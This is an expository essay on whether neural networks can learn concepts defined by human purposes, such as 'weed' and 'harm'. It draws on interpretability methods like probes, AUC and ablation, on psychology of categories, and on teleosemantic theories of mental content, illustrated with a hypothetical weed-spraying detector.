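# Can learned representations capture concepts defined by human purposes rather than appearance?

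## What a purpose-defined concept is, and how a network is tested for one

A purpose-defined concept is one whose membership depends partly on someone's goals, so two things can look the same even though only one belongs. *Weed* is the usual example. A potato plant is a crop in a potato field, but an identical plant that comes up among beets the next year is a weed. *Pest*, *obstacle* and *harm* work in a similar way. Membership in concepts of appearance, such as *striped* or *round*, does not depend on anyone's goals.

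Machine-learning systems now sort plants in photographs and flag harmful messages. They learn to do this from images and text, which record people's wishes only indirectly, so they may learn purpose-defined concepts or only the appearances that usually go with them. The question is partly philosophical, because it is not obvious what it would take for a network to have such a concept, and partly experimental. The answer matters in practice because anyone who tells a machine to avoid harm is relying on it to have the concept *harm*, or something close enough to it.

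### Three grades of dependence on purpose

The extension of a concept is everything, actual and possible, to which the concept correctly applies. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes two roles that concepts play. One is to sort things into members and non-members of the extension. The other is functional; for example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. The sorting can depend on purposes to different degrees.

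They enter least with things that people make for a use, such as knives. On the standard philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets out, an artifact is an object that someone made intentionally, by modifying some material, in order to accomplish a purpose. There are plenty of borderline cases. A stone that someone picks up and uses as a hammer wears into a sphere, and it is hard to name the blow at which it became a modified object. But the maker's purpose has usually left its mark on the shape. Knives have edges and handles, and a system that went by edges and handles alone would get most knives right. (There is some evidence that young children start out this way, telling artifacts from other things by shape and movement before function comes into it.)

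Nobody shapes weeds and pests to fit those categories. The Weed Science Society of America's fact sheet *Do you have a weed, noxious weed, invasive weed or “superweed”?* counts a plant as a weed if it causes economic losses or ecological damage, creates health problems for people or animals, or "is undesirable where it is growing". Similarly, under US pesticide law, in eCFR's *Pesticide Registration and Classification Procedures*, an organism is a pest only "under circumstances that make it deleterious to man or the environment", and the list of candidates includes "any plant growing where not wanted". A botanist could therefore describe a plant completely, including its genome, without knowing whether it was a weed or a pest.

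Value-laden categories depend most heavily on human purposes. A category is value-laden when nobody can apply it reliably without knowing a good deal about what people want. Suppose a cancer drug must have no important side effects. If it raises the level of a thyroid hormone by five percent and patients notice nothing, most people would call that unimportant. If it raises serotonin by five percent and patients' moods change markedly, most people would mind. A chemist who knew nothing of what people care about could describe both changes equally well, but would have no reason to list one and leave out the other. *Weed* also depends on human goals, but to a lesser degree. A beet grower can state the relevant goal in a sentence, whereas nobody has a short statement of all the goals that bear on *important*.

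Purposes can also group things that look different. In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people construct to serve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". A lamp, a bicycle and a box of records share very little except that somebody clearing out a house might sell them. Psychologists call these goal-derived categories. They pose the converse of the weed problem for a learner that groups things by likeness, because it has to group things that look different.

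### The difference in symbols

Write C for the rule that returns 1 when a concept applies and 0 when it does not. For an appearance concept the rule needs only the item, x, so it is a function C(x). A purpose-defined concept needs the item, the setting k in which it stands, and the goal g of whoever's purposes count: C(x, k, g). What makes the concept purpose-defined is that for at least one item and setting, a change of goal alone changes the answer:

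C(x, k, g) ≠ C(x, k, g′)

A concept can depend on the setting without being defined by a purpose. Whether a plant is indoors, for example, depends on where it stands and not on what anyone wants. For a knife, g is the maker's goal, which is already fixed when the knife reaches the kitchen, so it is still a knife in a museum. For a weed, g is the goal of whoever tends the ground, and it can change overnight.

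Membership is still not arbitrary, because C has only one value once x, k and g are given. For example, a farmhand who pulls up the beet crop and leaves the thistles is wrong about which plants are weeds.

A system that receives only x is in a worse position. Freiesleben describes trained networks as approximating conditional probabilities, the chance of each label given the input. Suppose that 70 percent of the mint plants in some collection are wanted and 30 percent are weeds, and that the two groups look alike. A system that sees only the plant can then do no better than answer "wanted" every time. It will be wrong in 30 percent of cases, and more pictures of mint will not lower that figure. Real photographs usually allow better accuracy because they show part of the setting, which often hints at the goal. If a plant stands in a sown row, somebody probably put it there. A feature like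 this is a cue to purpose, meaning that it correlates with what people want but is not itself what they want. A system can label many plants correctly using such cues, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether it has the concept.

### From an input to a score

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed function. During training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody assigns meanings to individual units during this process.

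A network receives an image as the brightness and colour of its pixels, and text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) explains that a language model first maps each token to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and that every later layer turns the whole set of vectors into a new set. The network's learned representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activity at that layer, which can be written as a vector h.

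A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors to see whether they can read some piece of information from them. To probe for *weed*, a researcher collects pictures with the labels "weed" and "not weed", runs each through the network, and records h. The network's own weights stay as they are. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

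comes out high for the weeds and low for everything else, and checks the result on pictures that played no part in the fitting. Because the score is a weighted sum, this is a linear probe, and w amounts to a direction in the space of possible activity patterns.

The probe is kept simple because a sufficiently flexible one might work out the answer itself from scraps of information in h, and its success would then reflect its own computation rather than what h represents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend simple probes for this reason in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals. As a control, they also recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that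 h represents the concept. *What are They Thinking?* instead compresses h to fewer and fewer dimensions, which leaves the probe with fewer weights to fit, and checks whether the probe remains accurate.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUC (also AUROC), short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three weeds score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two crop plants score 0.6 and 0.2, the weed scores higher in five of the six possible weed-crop pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe's ranking is backwards. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require a cut-off above which a score counts as "weed".

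AUC depends heavily on which negatives are in the test. Suppose a probe responds only to whether something is a leafy, untidy plant. Ninety of every hundred negatives are fence posts, boots and bare soil, which the probe always ranks below the weeds. The other ten are crop plants that it cannot tell from weeds at all. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, which looks excellent, but it would be 0.5 on the crop plants alone.

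Those ten are hard negatives: test items that resemble members of the category on the surface and do not belong to it. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate it with apples. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, a brain response to colour will pass for a response to ripeness. Their remedy is to vary the two separately, for instance with a variety that can be green when ripe. (An unripe apple that is already red would be the hard negative.) They also give a measure. With s for ripeness, n for colour and r for the response, it is

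I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

The denominator is the uncertainty about ripeness that remains once the colour is known, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. The ratio is zero for a response to colour alone, however well that response predicted ripeness in the original experiment.

Real networks fall into this trap. Freiesleben cites a well-known case in which a network could separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful requests were more than 98 percent accurate on test data similar to their training data, but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The ideal hard negative for a purpose-defined concept is stricter than anything in these examples, because it keeps x exactly the same and changes only k or g.

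### Three questions about a network and a concept

If someone asks whether a network "has" the concept *weed*, they may mean whether information about what is a weed can be read from its activity, whether some internal state represents weeds, or whether what counts as a weed guides its behaviour. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make related distinctions, for both brains and machines, between the information a state carries, its format, and how the rest of the system uses it.

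Probes test whether information can be read out of a representation. A linear probe that still ranks weeds above good hard negatives, and beats the random-label control, shows that the representation contains the information in an accessible form. The information may still be present when a probe fails, but in a form that a linear probe can't read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output contains enough information to identify an object, though no linear readout can extract it until later stages of the visual system reformat the signal.

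Whether a network state represents weeds depends on which of its responses would count as errors. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets, in which people often see faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area detects things that are either faces or outlets, and it does so perfectly. Calling its response to an outlet an error requires a reason to think its function is to detect faces. Similarly, a network state that is active for every dandelion, including those a grower sells for salad, might represent weeds and sometimes be wrong, or represent dandelions and always be right. A higher AUC would not show which. The relevant evidence is the task that shaped the state and the pattern of cases in which it causes the system to make mistakes, though philosophers disagree about how to weigh these. *A Mathematical Philosophy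 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives three conditions for being a representation: the state must carry the information, be used, and be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include the last condition.

To find out whether a state guides behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it. One method that Barez and colleagues describe removes from h whatever lies along the probe's direction,

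h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the network carry on from h̃. If its output gets worse at the task, the information was probably doing some work, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, the network may have ignored the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A probe can read information from a network even when that information does not guide the network's output. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes on five language-model set-ups detected text with a planted error at AUCs of 0.985 and above, but predicted whether the error would turn a right answer into a wrong one at AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.53, close to chance. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of the small language model Gemma-2-2B fed a probe for toxic language and which fed the model's next-token prediction.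 Deleting the features that fed only the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Deleting the features that fed only the next-token prediction changed the token every time and left the probe's average score at 101.8.

This split is striking, but it comes partly from the procedure, because Palit and colleagues sorted the features by what they fed before deleting them. When they deleted the features that fed both, the score fell by 66 points and the next token changed in 38 percent of prompts. This suggests that the model used some of the readable signal. Much of the signal had no effect on the very next token, but that token is only a narrow sample of what a model does.

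Swapping activity between two inputs is a more direct test for purpose-defined concepts. An experimenter can give a language model the same description of a mint plant twice, once from a gardener who planted it and once from a neighbour whose lawn it has invaded, and ask what to do about it. The experimenter then replaces the component of activity along the *weed* direction in the gardener's version with the one from the neighbour's. If the advice moves from watering the plant towards pulling it up, that component affects the advice, and the plant's appearance cannot explain the change because both versions describe the same plant. The wording of the two people's wishes still differs, so the experimenter would have to phrase them in many ways before ruling out that the model was responding to a word like "invaded".

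## How purposes settle what belongs to a category

### One job, many mechanisms

A sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz alarm clock can be made of entirely different materials, and the sundial has no moving parts. People count all three as clocks because they are for telling the time. *Clock* is a functional kind, meaning that its members share what they do or are for, and may share little else.

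Philosophers call such kinds multiply realizable, meaning that relevantly different mechanisms can do the same job. The term comes from debates about the mind. People remember things with the hippocampus, for example, whereas bees use the mushroom bodies, a quite different structure. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives this as a reason to think that memory has no single physical basis. Not every difference is relevant, as Polger and Lawrence Shapiro illustrate with watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017). Digital and analogue watches realize the kind in two ways because they keep time by different mechanisms, but a slight difference in the length of two analogue watches' minute hands does not count.

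Shapiro has also argued that a category of this sort isn't a single kind. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, explains the argument with two corkscrews, a winged one and a waiter's. If they pull corks through different causal properties, they belong to different kinds, and *corkscrew* is just a word that covers both. If the properties are the same, there is one kind but only one way of realizing it.

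Weiskopf replies that things with different mechanisms can still have much in common besides their function. In the horseshoe crab's compound eye, for example, the nerve fibres that link neighbouring units form something close to a random tangle, while a mammal's retina has orderly layers, many more types of cell and different chemical messengers. Yet in both, strongly stimulated cells dampen the signals of their neighbours, which sharpens edges. Both animals also see Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient. The usual explanation is that the dampening produces the stripes, though Weiskopf warns that this may be wrong. He concludes that a shared function makes a real kind only where the members also share many other properties, and not by chance, which has to be checked case by case.

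A category defined by purpose is easier to learn from appearance when its members look alike. Most household clocks have a dial with twelve divisions or a row of digits because people have to be able to read them, so a network can recognize clocks by these features without any information about what they are for. Things to sell at a garage sale have no common appearance that a network could use in this way.

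### Whose purpose counts

The usual view is that an artifact's category depends on its maker's purpose. Many artifacts have names that state a function, such as *screwdriver*, and *Produced to Use* notes that some philosophers treat functions as the essences of artifacts. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Lynne Rudder Baker holds that an artifact must have an intended function, and that this is why it can malfunction. A dead telephone is still a telephone because of what somebody meant it to do, and it is defective because it can't do that. On Amie Thomasson's version, as the metaphysician Koslicki summarises it, a chair is the product of a largely successful intention to make a chair.

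If either of them is right, an object's kind is settled when somebody makes it, and the learner's difficulty is getting evidence of what that kind is. Nobody could tell a stopped clock from a stage prop with painted hands in a photograph, though only the first is a clock. But the right answer for each object is the same whoever asks, so one label per object is enough to train on.

In 2003, the psychologists Steven Sloman and Barbara Malt rejected the view that people classify artifacts by their intended function or by the kind their creator had in mind. They concluded that people do not treat artifacts as belonging to stable kinds, and that the category depends on the task. Someone naming an empty jam jar will call it a jar, but someone tidying a desk may put it with the pencil holders, and someone sorting the rubbish will put it with the wine bottles. These people classify the jar differently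 without being mistaken about what its maker intended.

Baker could be right about what telephones are while Sloman and Malt are right about how people sort them. (Güngör (2023) defends pluralism within metaphysics too, arguing that people's practices with artifacts vary too much for a single account of artifact kinds to fit them all.) But a network learns from the labels and sentences that people produce, so the psychological claim matters more for a learner. If Sloman and Malt are right, a photograph with one label records the answer to one task, usually naming, and a system must also be given the task as input to sort jars as people do. In the notation C(x, k, g), the goal g would then belong to whoever is doing the sorting, as it does with weeds, rather than to the maker.

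### Weeds on the scale of naturalness

A category that depends on what a gardener wants may not seem to be a real division among plants. Philosophers discuss this issue using the term "natural kinds", in which the word "natural" is misleading. Khalidi points out in *Natural Kinds* (2023) that they mostly mean to contrast these kinds with arbitrary groupings, such as the chemical elements whose English names start with "b". The term therefore doesn't exclude kinds of artifact by definition.

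According to Koslicki's *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008), realists expect a natural kind to support inferences from observed members to new ones, to figure in laws of nature, and to help explain why things happen. Copper does well on all three, while *objects currently in my visual field* does badly. For example, if every sample of copper so far has conducted electricity, we can infer that the next one will too. Koslicki suggests that naturalness may be a matter of degree, and that *chair* may, for all we know, be more natural than *weed* or *shrub*, even though chairs are made by people and weeds grow by themselves.

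She does not explain why, but the reason may have to do with inference. If you know that something is a chair, you can predict roughly how high the seat is and that it will probably bear your weight. You can predict less about a plant if you know only that it is a weed, beyond the fact that somebody would like it gone.

The philosopher John Dupré is more willing to accept categories that serve practical ends. He holds that there are many ways to divide things into kinds, which often cut across one another and can all be real, a position he calls promiscuous realism. Dupré (2025) gives the example of cedar in *Disorder*. To a carpenter, cedar is a wood that resists rot and keeps moths away. In Europe it generally comes from the genus *Cedrus*, while in America the name covers a juniper and a species of cypress. Botanists would not group these trees together, but their wood resists rot, so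 a carpenter who relies on the category will make good predictions. Biologists use more than two dozen definitions of a species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology or genetics, and Dupré sees no reason to expect one of them to serve every purpose.

Dupré's argument works well for cedar because the purpose picks out properties that the wood has anyway. It is harder to apply to *weed*, because a plant's own properties do not settle whether it is a weed. Being unwanted is a real fact about the plant's situation, as Dupré could reply, but it is a relation between the plant and a person.

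Research on how different cultures classify plants, animals and soils shows that purposes can determine what belongs to a category. Ludwig (2017), in *Letting go of "Natural Kind"*, defines a special purpose kind as one whose extension depends directly on human use. *Edible mushroom* is an example, but *bolete mushroom* is not, even in a place where all the boletes happen to be edible. If somebody introduced a poisonous bolete there, it would still be a bolete but not an edible mushroom. Such kinds vary in how much else their members share. Plants with the same medical use may share a chemical, whereas the Tzeltal Maya of Chiapas have a very general category for useless mushrooms, whose members may have little else in common.

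Maya farmers in Yucatán, by contrast, tell soil types apart by properties such as colour and gravel, but their purposes determine which differences they name. An international soil classification puts *Ch'och'ol* and *Chichlu'um* in the same class. The farmers separate them because the first suits their traditional rotation of maize, beans and pumpkins, while they mainly use the second for chilli and sweet potatoes. Once the types are established, anyone can sort the soil by inspecting it.

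A network trained on labelled photographs could in principle learn the soil types as well as a farmer's child does, without representing farming at all. It could not reliably learn *edible mushroom* this way, because a poisonous mushroom may look like an edible one. Some growers use *weed* for a fixed list of species, which works like a soil type, but no such list would settle whether a potato growing among beets is a weed.

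Practical needs do not explain every folk category. The anthropologist Harold Conklin recorded more than 1,800 plant categories at the most specific level among the Hanunóo in the Philippines, for a flora that botanists divide into fewer than 1,300 species. Ludwig reports that this work helped to overturn the assumption that peoples like the Hanunóo classified plants mainly by their uses.

### The best example and the average example

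Besides deciding what belongs to a category, people judge some members to be better examples than others. American students, for instance, think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In ordinary taxonomic categories, such as *bird* or *fruit*, the best examples tend to be those most similar to the other members on average. Psychologists call this average similarity *family resemblance*, or closeness to the central tendency.

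Barsalou first tested whether goal-derived categories have better and worse examples. In one experiment from his 1983 paper, participants received eight sets of six items, each set with a short story and a category such as "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia" or "things that could fall on your head". They picked out the items that belonged to the category, then ranked all six by how good an example each was. Across the paper's experiments, good and bad examples differed as much as they do in common categories.

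In a second paper, in 1985, Barsalou tested whether good examples of a category are those with the strongest family resemblance to other members or those closest to an ideal, the feature that would best serve the category's goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on ad hoc categories, closeness to the ideal predicted people's ratings in the goal-derived categories and family resemblance did not. Few if any members need to reach the ideal, and hardly any foods have zero calories. People also gave higher ratings to items they had often encountered in that role, so a familiar diet food has an advantage regardless of its calories. Ideals had some influence in taxonomic categories too. For example, being nutritious and resembling other vegetables both made something a better example of a vegetable.

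The entry also describes how people form these categories, which differs from how a network learns from labelled pictures. Someone in Glasgow who wants a holiday destination reachable by train, with as few stops as possible, already has the category and its ideal before thinking of examples such as Inverness, London or Brussels.

Trees are a harder case for ideals than diet foods, because trees resemble each other, while diet foods have little in common besides their purpose. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area and 20 undergraduates to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 local species was, on a seven-point scale. The experts were 5 taxonomists, 9 landscapers and 10 people who maintained trees in parks.

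Two of the measures came from an earlier study in which the experts were asked to sort cards with the names of the same species, grouping trees that "go together by nature". A species' average similarity was based on how close it was to all the others in these sortings. Many experts also made a pile of "weed trees", which have weak wood and drop branches, make a mess or come up where nobody wants them. A species' weediness score was the number of times experts put it in such a pile. The typical heights came from field guides.

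Lynch and colleagues then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the experts' ratings when the other measures were held constant. The correlation was −0.59 for weediness, 0.54 for height, and only 0.35 in absolute value for average similarity. (The paper's text reports these as percentages of variance, but they are correlations. Squaring them gives about 35, 29 and 12 percent.) A statistical model using all the measures accounted for 69 percent of the variance in the experts' ratings, and still accounted for 65 percent without average similarity. The undergraduates' ratings followed familiarity almost entirely, with a correlation of 0.88.

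The experts ranked white oak first and grey dogwood, which grows to about 13 feet, last. They tended to favour tall trees, but not necessarily the tallest. The five top-rated species average about 65 feet, against 51 for the whole sample. Eastern cottonwood, the tallest species in the sample at 88 feet, ranked only 29th, but eleven experts had marked it as a weed when sorting the species into piles. Little-leaf linden, at 85 feet, ranked 22nd even though no expert had marked it as a weed.

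Weediness is better evidence than height that purposes shape the category, because weed trees are a nuisance to the people who look after them. Weediness mattered in all three groups of experts. One of these groups, the taxonomists, had made no goal-related piles when sorting the cards, though it had only five members. But the weediness scores and the ratings came from the same experts, so the result partly shows that their opinions are consistent. Height may matter for a reason unrelated to anyone's goals. Lynch and colleagues suggest that it helps to distinguish trees from shrubs and other plants. They also considered whether tall trees are better examples because they give shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade.

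The undergraduates' ratings are weak evidence either way. The students rated names, many of them unfamiliar, and their only similarity measure came from scientific taxonomy. Lynch and colleagues concede that similarity might have mattered if the students had judged it themselves from pictures.

### A test for learners

These experiments suggest a way to test any system that has learned a category. Suppose it has learned from five foods that people eat on diets, with 10, 70, 80, 90 and 150 calories a serving, and suppose for simplicity that they differ in nothing else. Write v(x) for the calories in food x, v̄ for the average of the foods so far, and v\* for the ideal. A learner that groups by similarity should rate examples by

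−|v(x) − v̄|

and one that has the goal should rate them by

−|v(x) − v\*|

The average is 80 and the ideal is 0, so the first learner puts the 80-calorie food at the centre of the category and the second puts the 10-calorie food there. They disagree even more about a new drink with no calories. It is further from the average than any of the five foods, so the first learner rates it the worst example, while the second rates it the best. To apply the first formula to a network, a researcher would replace calories with the activity vector h and measure its distance from the average vector of the members.

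The two predictions have to differ on the items used. Lynch and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist Scott Atran, who used 104 pictures of Central American birds. Students in Michigan chose small perching birds as the truest birds. These were also the most similar to the rest, so either kind of learner could have given those answers. The Itzaj Maya of Guatemala chose the wild turkey, which is not much like other birds but is beautiful and has tasty meat.

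A system can pass this test without having the goal. A linear probe trained to separate diet foods from fattening ones will score foods higher the fewer calories they have, even below the lowest calorie count in its training data. It will rank the zero-calorie drink first because that drink is furthest from the fattening foods. The experts' preference for tall trees may have a similar source, if height matters because it separates trees from shrubs. Familiarity can also produce the right ranking. Many people have written that celery is good for a diet, and a language model could repeat this without using the calorie content.

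A stricter version keeps the items the same and changes the goal. The researcher describes some unfamiliar foods by their weight and calories, then asks which are best to eat on a diet and which are best to carry on a long walk, where food should be light but provide plenty of energy. A system that uses the goal should more or less reverse its ranking, while a fixed score for "diet food" would not change. Trees allow the same comparison, though whether trained models can manage it has to be tested. The experts in Chicago ranked the sugar maple second of the 48 species. Local ecologists regard it as a destructive weed because it grows well in shade and blocks sunlight from oak seedlings, so switching from the landscaper's goals to the ecologist's should move it from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom.

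## When an internal state stands for a purpose and not a look

A network state that is active for every dandelion might stand for dandelions, or it might stand for weeds and misclassify the dandelions that a grower sells for salad. Philosophers call what a state stands for its content and have several theories of what determines it.

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that a state could then never misrepresent anything. For example, a brain area that responded to both faces and electrical outlets would represent "face or outlet", so responding to an outlet would not be a mistake.

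### Success as the test of content

According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on the function it was selected or trained to serve. This is function in the biological sense. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we can call it defective. Selection can also occur through learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske appealed to conditioning, and David Papineau to learning more generally, so the approach can in principle apply to a trained network.

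Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the idea with vervet monkeys in Kenya, which have three alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the first call, look up when they hear the second, and look down when they hear the third. Following Ruth Millikan, Papineau distinguishes the producer of a signal, here the monkey that calls, from its consumer, the monkey that reacts. Looking up helps the consumer only when an eagle is near, so the second call means "eagle". By the same reasoning, the first means "leopard" and the third means "snake".

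In general, suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and selection has favoured this consumer because it achieves some end E. Then R represents the condition under which B brings about E. The producer of R and its consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

Under this rule, a signal's usual cause does not determine its content. Papineau imagines, without claiming this of real vervets, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. If ignoring an eagle does a monkey 1,000 times as much harm as a needless glance upwards, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above roughly one in a thousand. Nearly all the calls could then be false alarms and still mean "eagle", because the false alarms never benefited any monkey.

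### What the frog's state means

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether that state means "food", "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". The dispute is a simple version of the question about weeds, because "small, dark, moving thing" describes how the target looks and "food" describes what the frog needs it for.

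In 1990 Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether the function of a frog's detector is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in some pond all the flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Then any frog that benefited from snapping at flies benefited equally from snapping at small, dark, moving things. A biologist can describe the detector's function either way, and nothing in the history of frogs makes one description better.

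Millikan's answer relies on the state's consumer, the prey-catching system that uses it. Selection favoured this system because it fed frogs, which it could do only when there was food where the frog snapped. The state therefore means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake, however much the pellet looks like a fly.

Papineau also starts from the consumer, but he thinks the state means "flying insect". He worries that the chain of benefits has no obvious end. Catching an insect does the frog no good unless the frog swallows it, swallowing does no good unless the frog digests it, and so on up to having offspring, so the state might as well mean "reproduction enhancer". To stop the chain, he gives each part of an animal a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The prey-catching system has done its job once the frog has caught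 the insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it.

Karen Neander works out what a state represents from the mechanism that produces it. She points out that selection can only favour abilities that some animals have. No frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured that ability. It favoured eyes that responded to small, dark, moving things, because these were often food. On her view, the state these eyes produce therefore represents how the thing looks, and a healthy frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has seen it correctly. Frogs can still make errors, since those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own legs.

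Fodor seems to be right that selection alone doesn't settle the content. His opponents each get a definite answer by adding a rule about which part of the selection history counts, but they disagree about the rule. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions Nicholas Agar, who thinks the state means "small, dark, moving frog food", and Daniel Dennett, who sees no harm in leaving the content indeterminate.) Which rule is better may depend on what we want to explain. Neander argues that hers fits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect surface features before anything deeper. Millikan's rule is more useful for explaining why frogs that snap are still around.

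A standard objection to Millikan suggests when a state is more likely to stand for a look. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red and a liking for red things. They climb a hill every dawn to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu might not recognise a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

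Papineau replies that the answer depends on how many uses the state has. If the state only sends kimu away from snorf, "no snorf here" is a reasonable reading. If it also helps them find apples and avoid blood, its content has to be a condition under which all of these activities succeed, which may well be redness. The same reasoning would apply to networks: a state that serves one task could stand for the purpose of that task, while a state in a general vision model that serves hundreds of tasks is more likely to stand for something visible that they all use.

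### Three contents for a weed detector

Suppose a company trains a network on photographs from beet fields in which annotators have labelled each plant as a weed or a crop. The company then connects the network to a sprayer, which fires whenever a certain internal state R is active. R might stand for a leaf pattern, for what the annotators call a weed, or for a plant that is unwanted where it grows. These readings give different verdicts on particular cases:

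| Case | Leaf pattern | What annotators call a weed | Plant unwanted here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud on the lens activates R | error | error | error |
| A deformed beet with thistle-like leaves activates R, though annotators who inspected it would call it a crop | correct | error | error |
| R stays inactive for a stray potato among the beets, and the annotators' rules count every potato as a crop | correct | correct | error |
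| A thistle that the grower is keeping for the bees activates R, and the annotators' rules count every thistle as a weed | correct | correct | error |

Applying these philosophers' views to weed detectors takes some extrapolation, since none of them had such systems in mind and Neander's theory is only about the senses. On Neander's rule, R stands for the leaf pattern, because training can only have favoured responses to things that affect the picture, and the grower's wishes are not visible in a leaf. Neander adds that when a system responds to one thing as a means of responding to another further back in the causal chain, it represents the one further back. The network responds to pixels as a means of responding to leaves, so R would not stand for an array of pixels.

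That addition might occasionally allow an internal state to stand for a purpose. A grower's wish for beets causes the beets to stand in rows, whereas a fly's food value does not make it small and dark. If R responds to a plant's position outside the row, someone could argue that in doing so it responds to the absence of such a wish. The argument would not work for a cue like leaf shape, which the grower's wishes don't affect.

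On Millikan's rule, R's content depends on what selected its consumers. In the network, these are the later layers, which turn R into a label. Training kept them as they are because their labels matched the annotators', so R stands for what the annotators call a weed. But selection may continue after training. If the company tries several versions of the network in customers' fields and keeps the one that leaves the fewest unwanted plants and kills the fewest wanted ones, success depends on the growers' wishes. R would then come to stand for plants that are unwanted where they grow. Papineau's rule would give the same two answers, and would also exclude later effects. For example, R would not stand for plants that lower the farm's profits, because profits also depend on the harvester and the price of sugar.

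Dretske's view is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He was troubled by certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down towards magnetic north, and so into sediment with little of the oxygen that harms them. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths. It is unclear whether the magnets have then failed to indicate a lack of oxygen or correctly indicated the local direction of north. In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature with only one way of detecting something does not determinately represent it. Having several ways isn't enough, because the state might then represent the whole list of cues. The creature has to be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing.

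A weed detector whose weights no longer change fails this requirement. If it relies on leaf shape and position, R could just as well stand for a combination of leaf shapes and positions. A detector that keeps learning has a better claim. Suppose the company gives it access to the grower's planting map and continues the training. If R itself becomes sensitive to the map, so that the same state now responds to a thistle-like leaf and to a potato that the map does not account for, the reading on which it stands for unwanted plants gains some support. If a separate state handles the map, R probably stands for the old cues. (Dretske seems to have dropped this as a general requirement two years later, and critics doubt that it solves the problem, but the experiment is worth doing anyway.)

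On most of these theories, two detectors with identical weights can differ in content because one was tuned on annotators' labels and the other on results in growers' fields. Many people find this hard to believe, and they object in the same way to what teleosemantics implies about Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person who comes into existence by chance in a swamp. On the standard version of the theory, his brain states have no content because he has no history of selection.

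The result isn't so strange, at least for the detectors. They will behave identically today, but people counted different outputs as mistakes when training each one. If the company keeps training each one as before, the detector tuned in the fields may learn to spare the thistles that a grower keeps for the bees, and the other will learn to spray them.

### Selection in models trained on text

A weed detector has a camera, but a language model trained only on text has had no contact with plants, and some researchers have concluded that its states can only be about words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used in 2020 to support this conclusion. Two people on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A clever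 octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It can produce sensible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered one and has no way to connect the signal to the fruit.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's states can be about things outside text if they meet two conditions from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the thing through some causal chain, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

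They think the causal condition is fairly easy to meet. People who write about mint have usually seen some, so their writing carries information about mint, and a model trained on that writing is causally connected to mint through them. Humans often rely on other people's words in the same way. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their words still refer to it.

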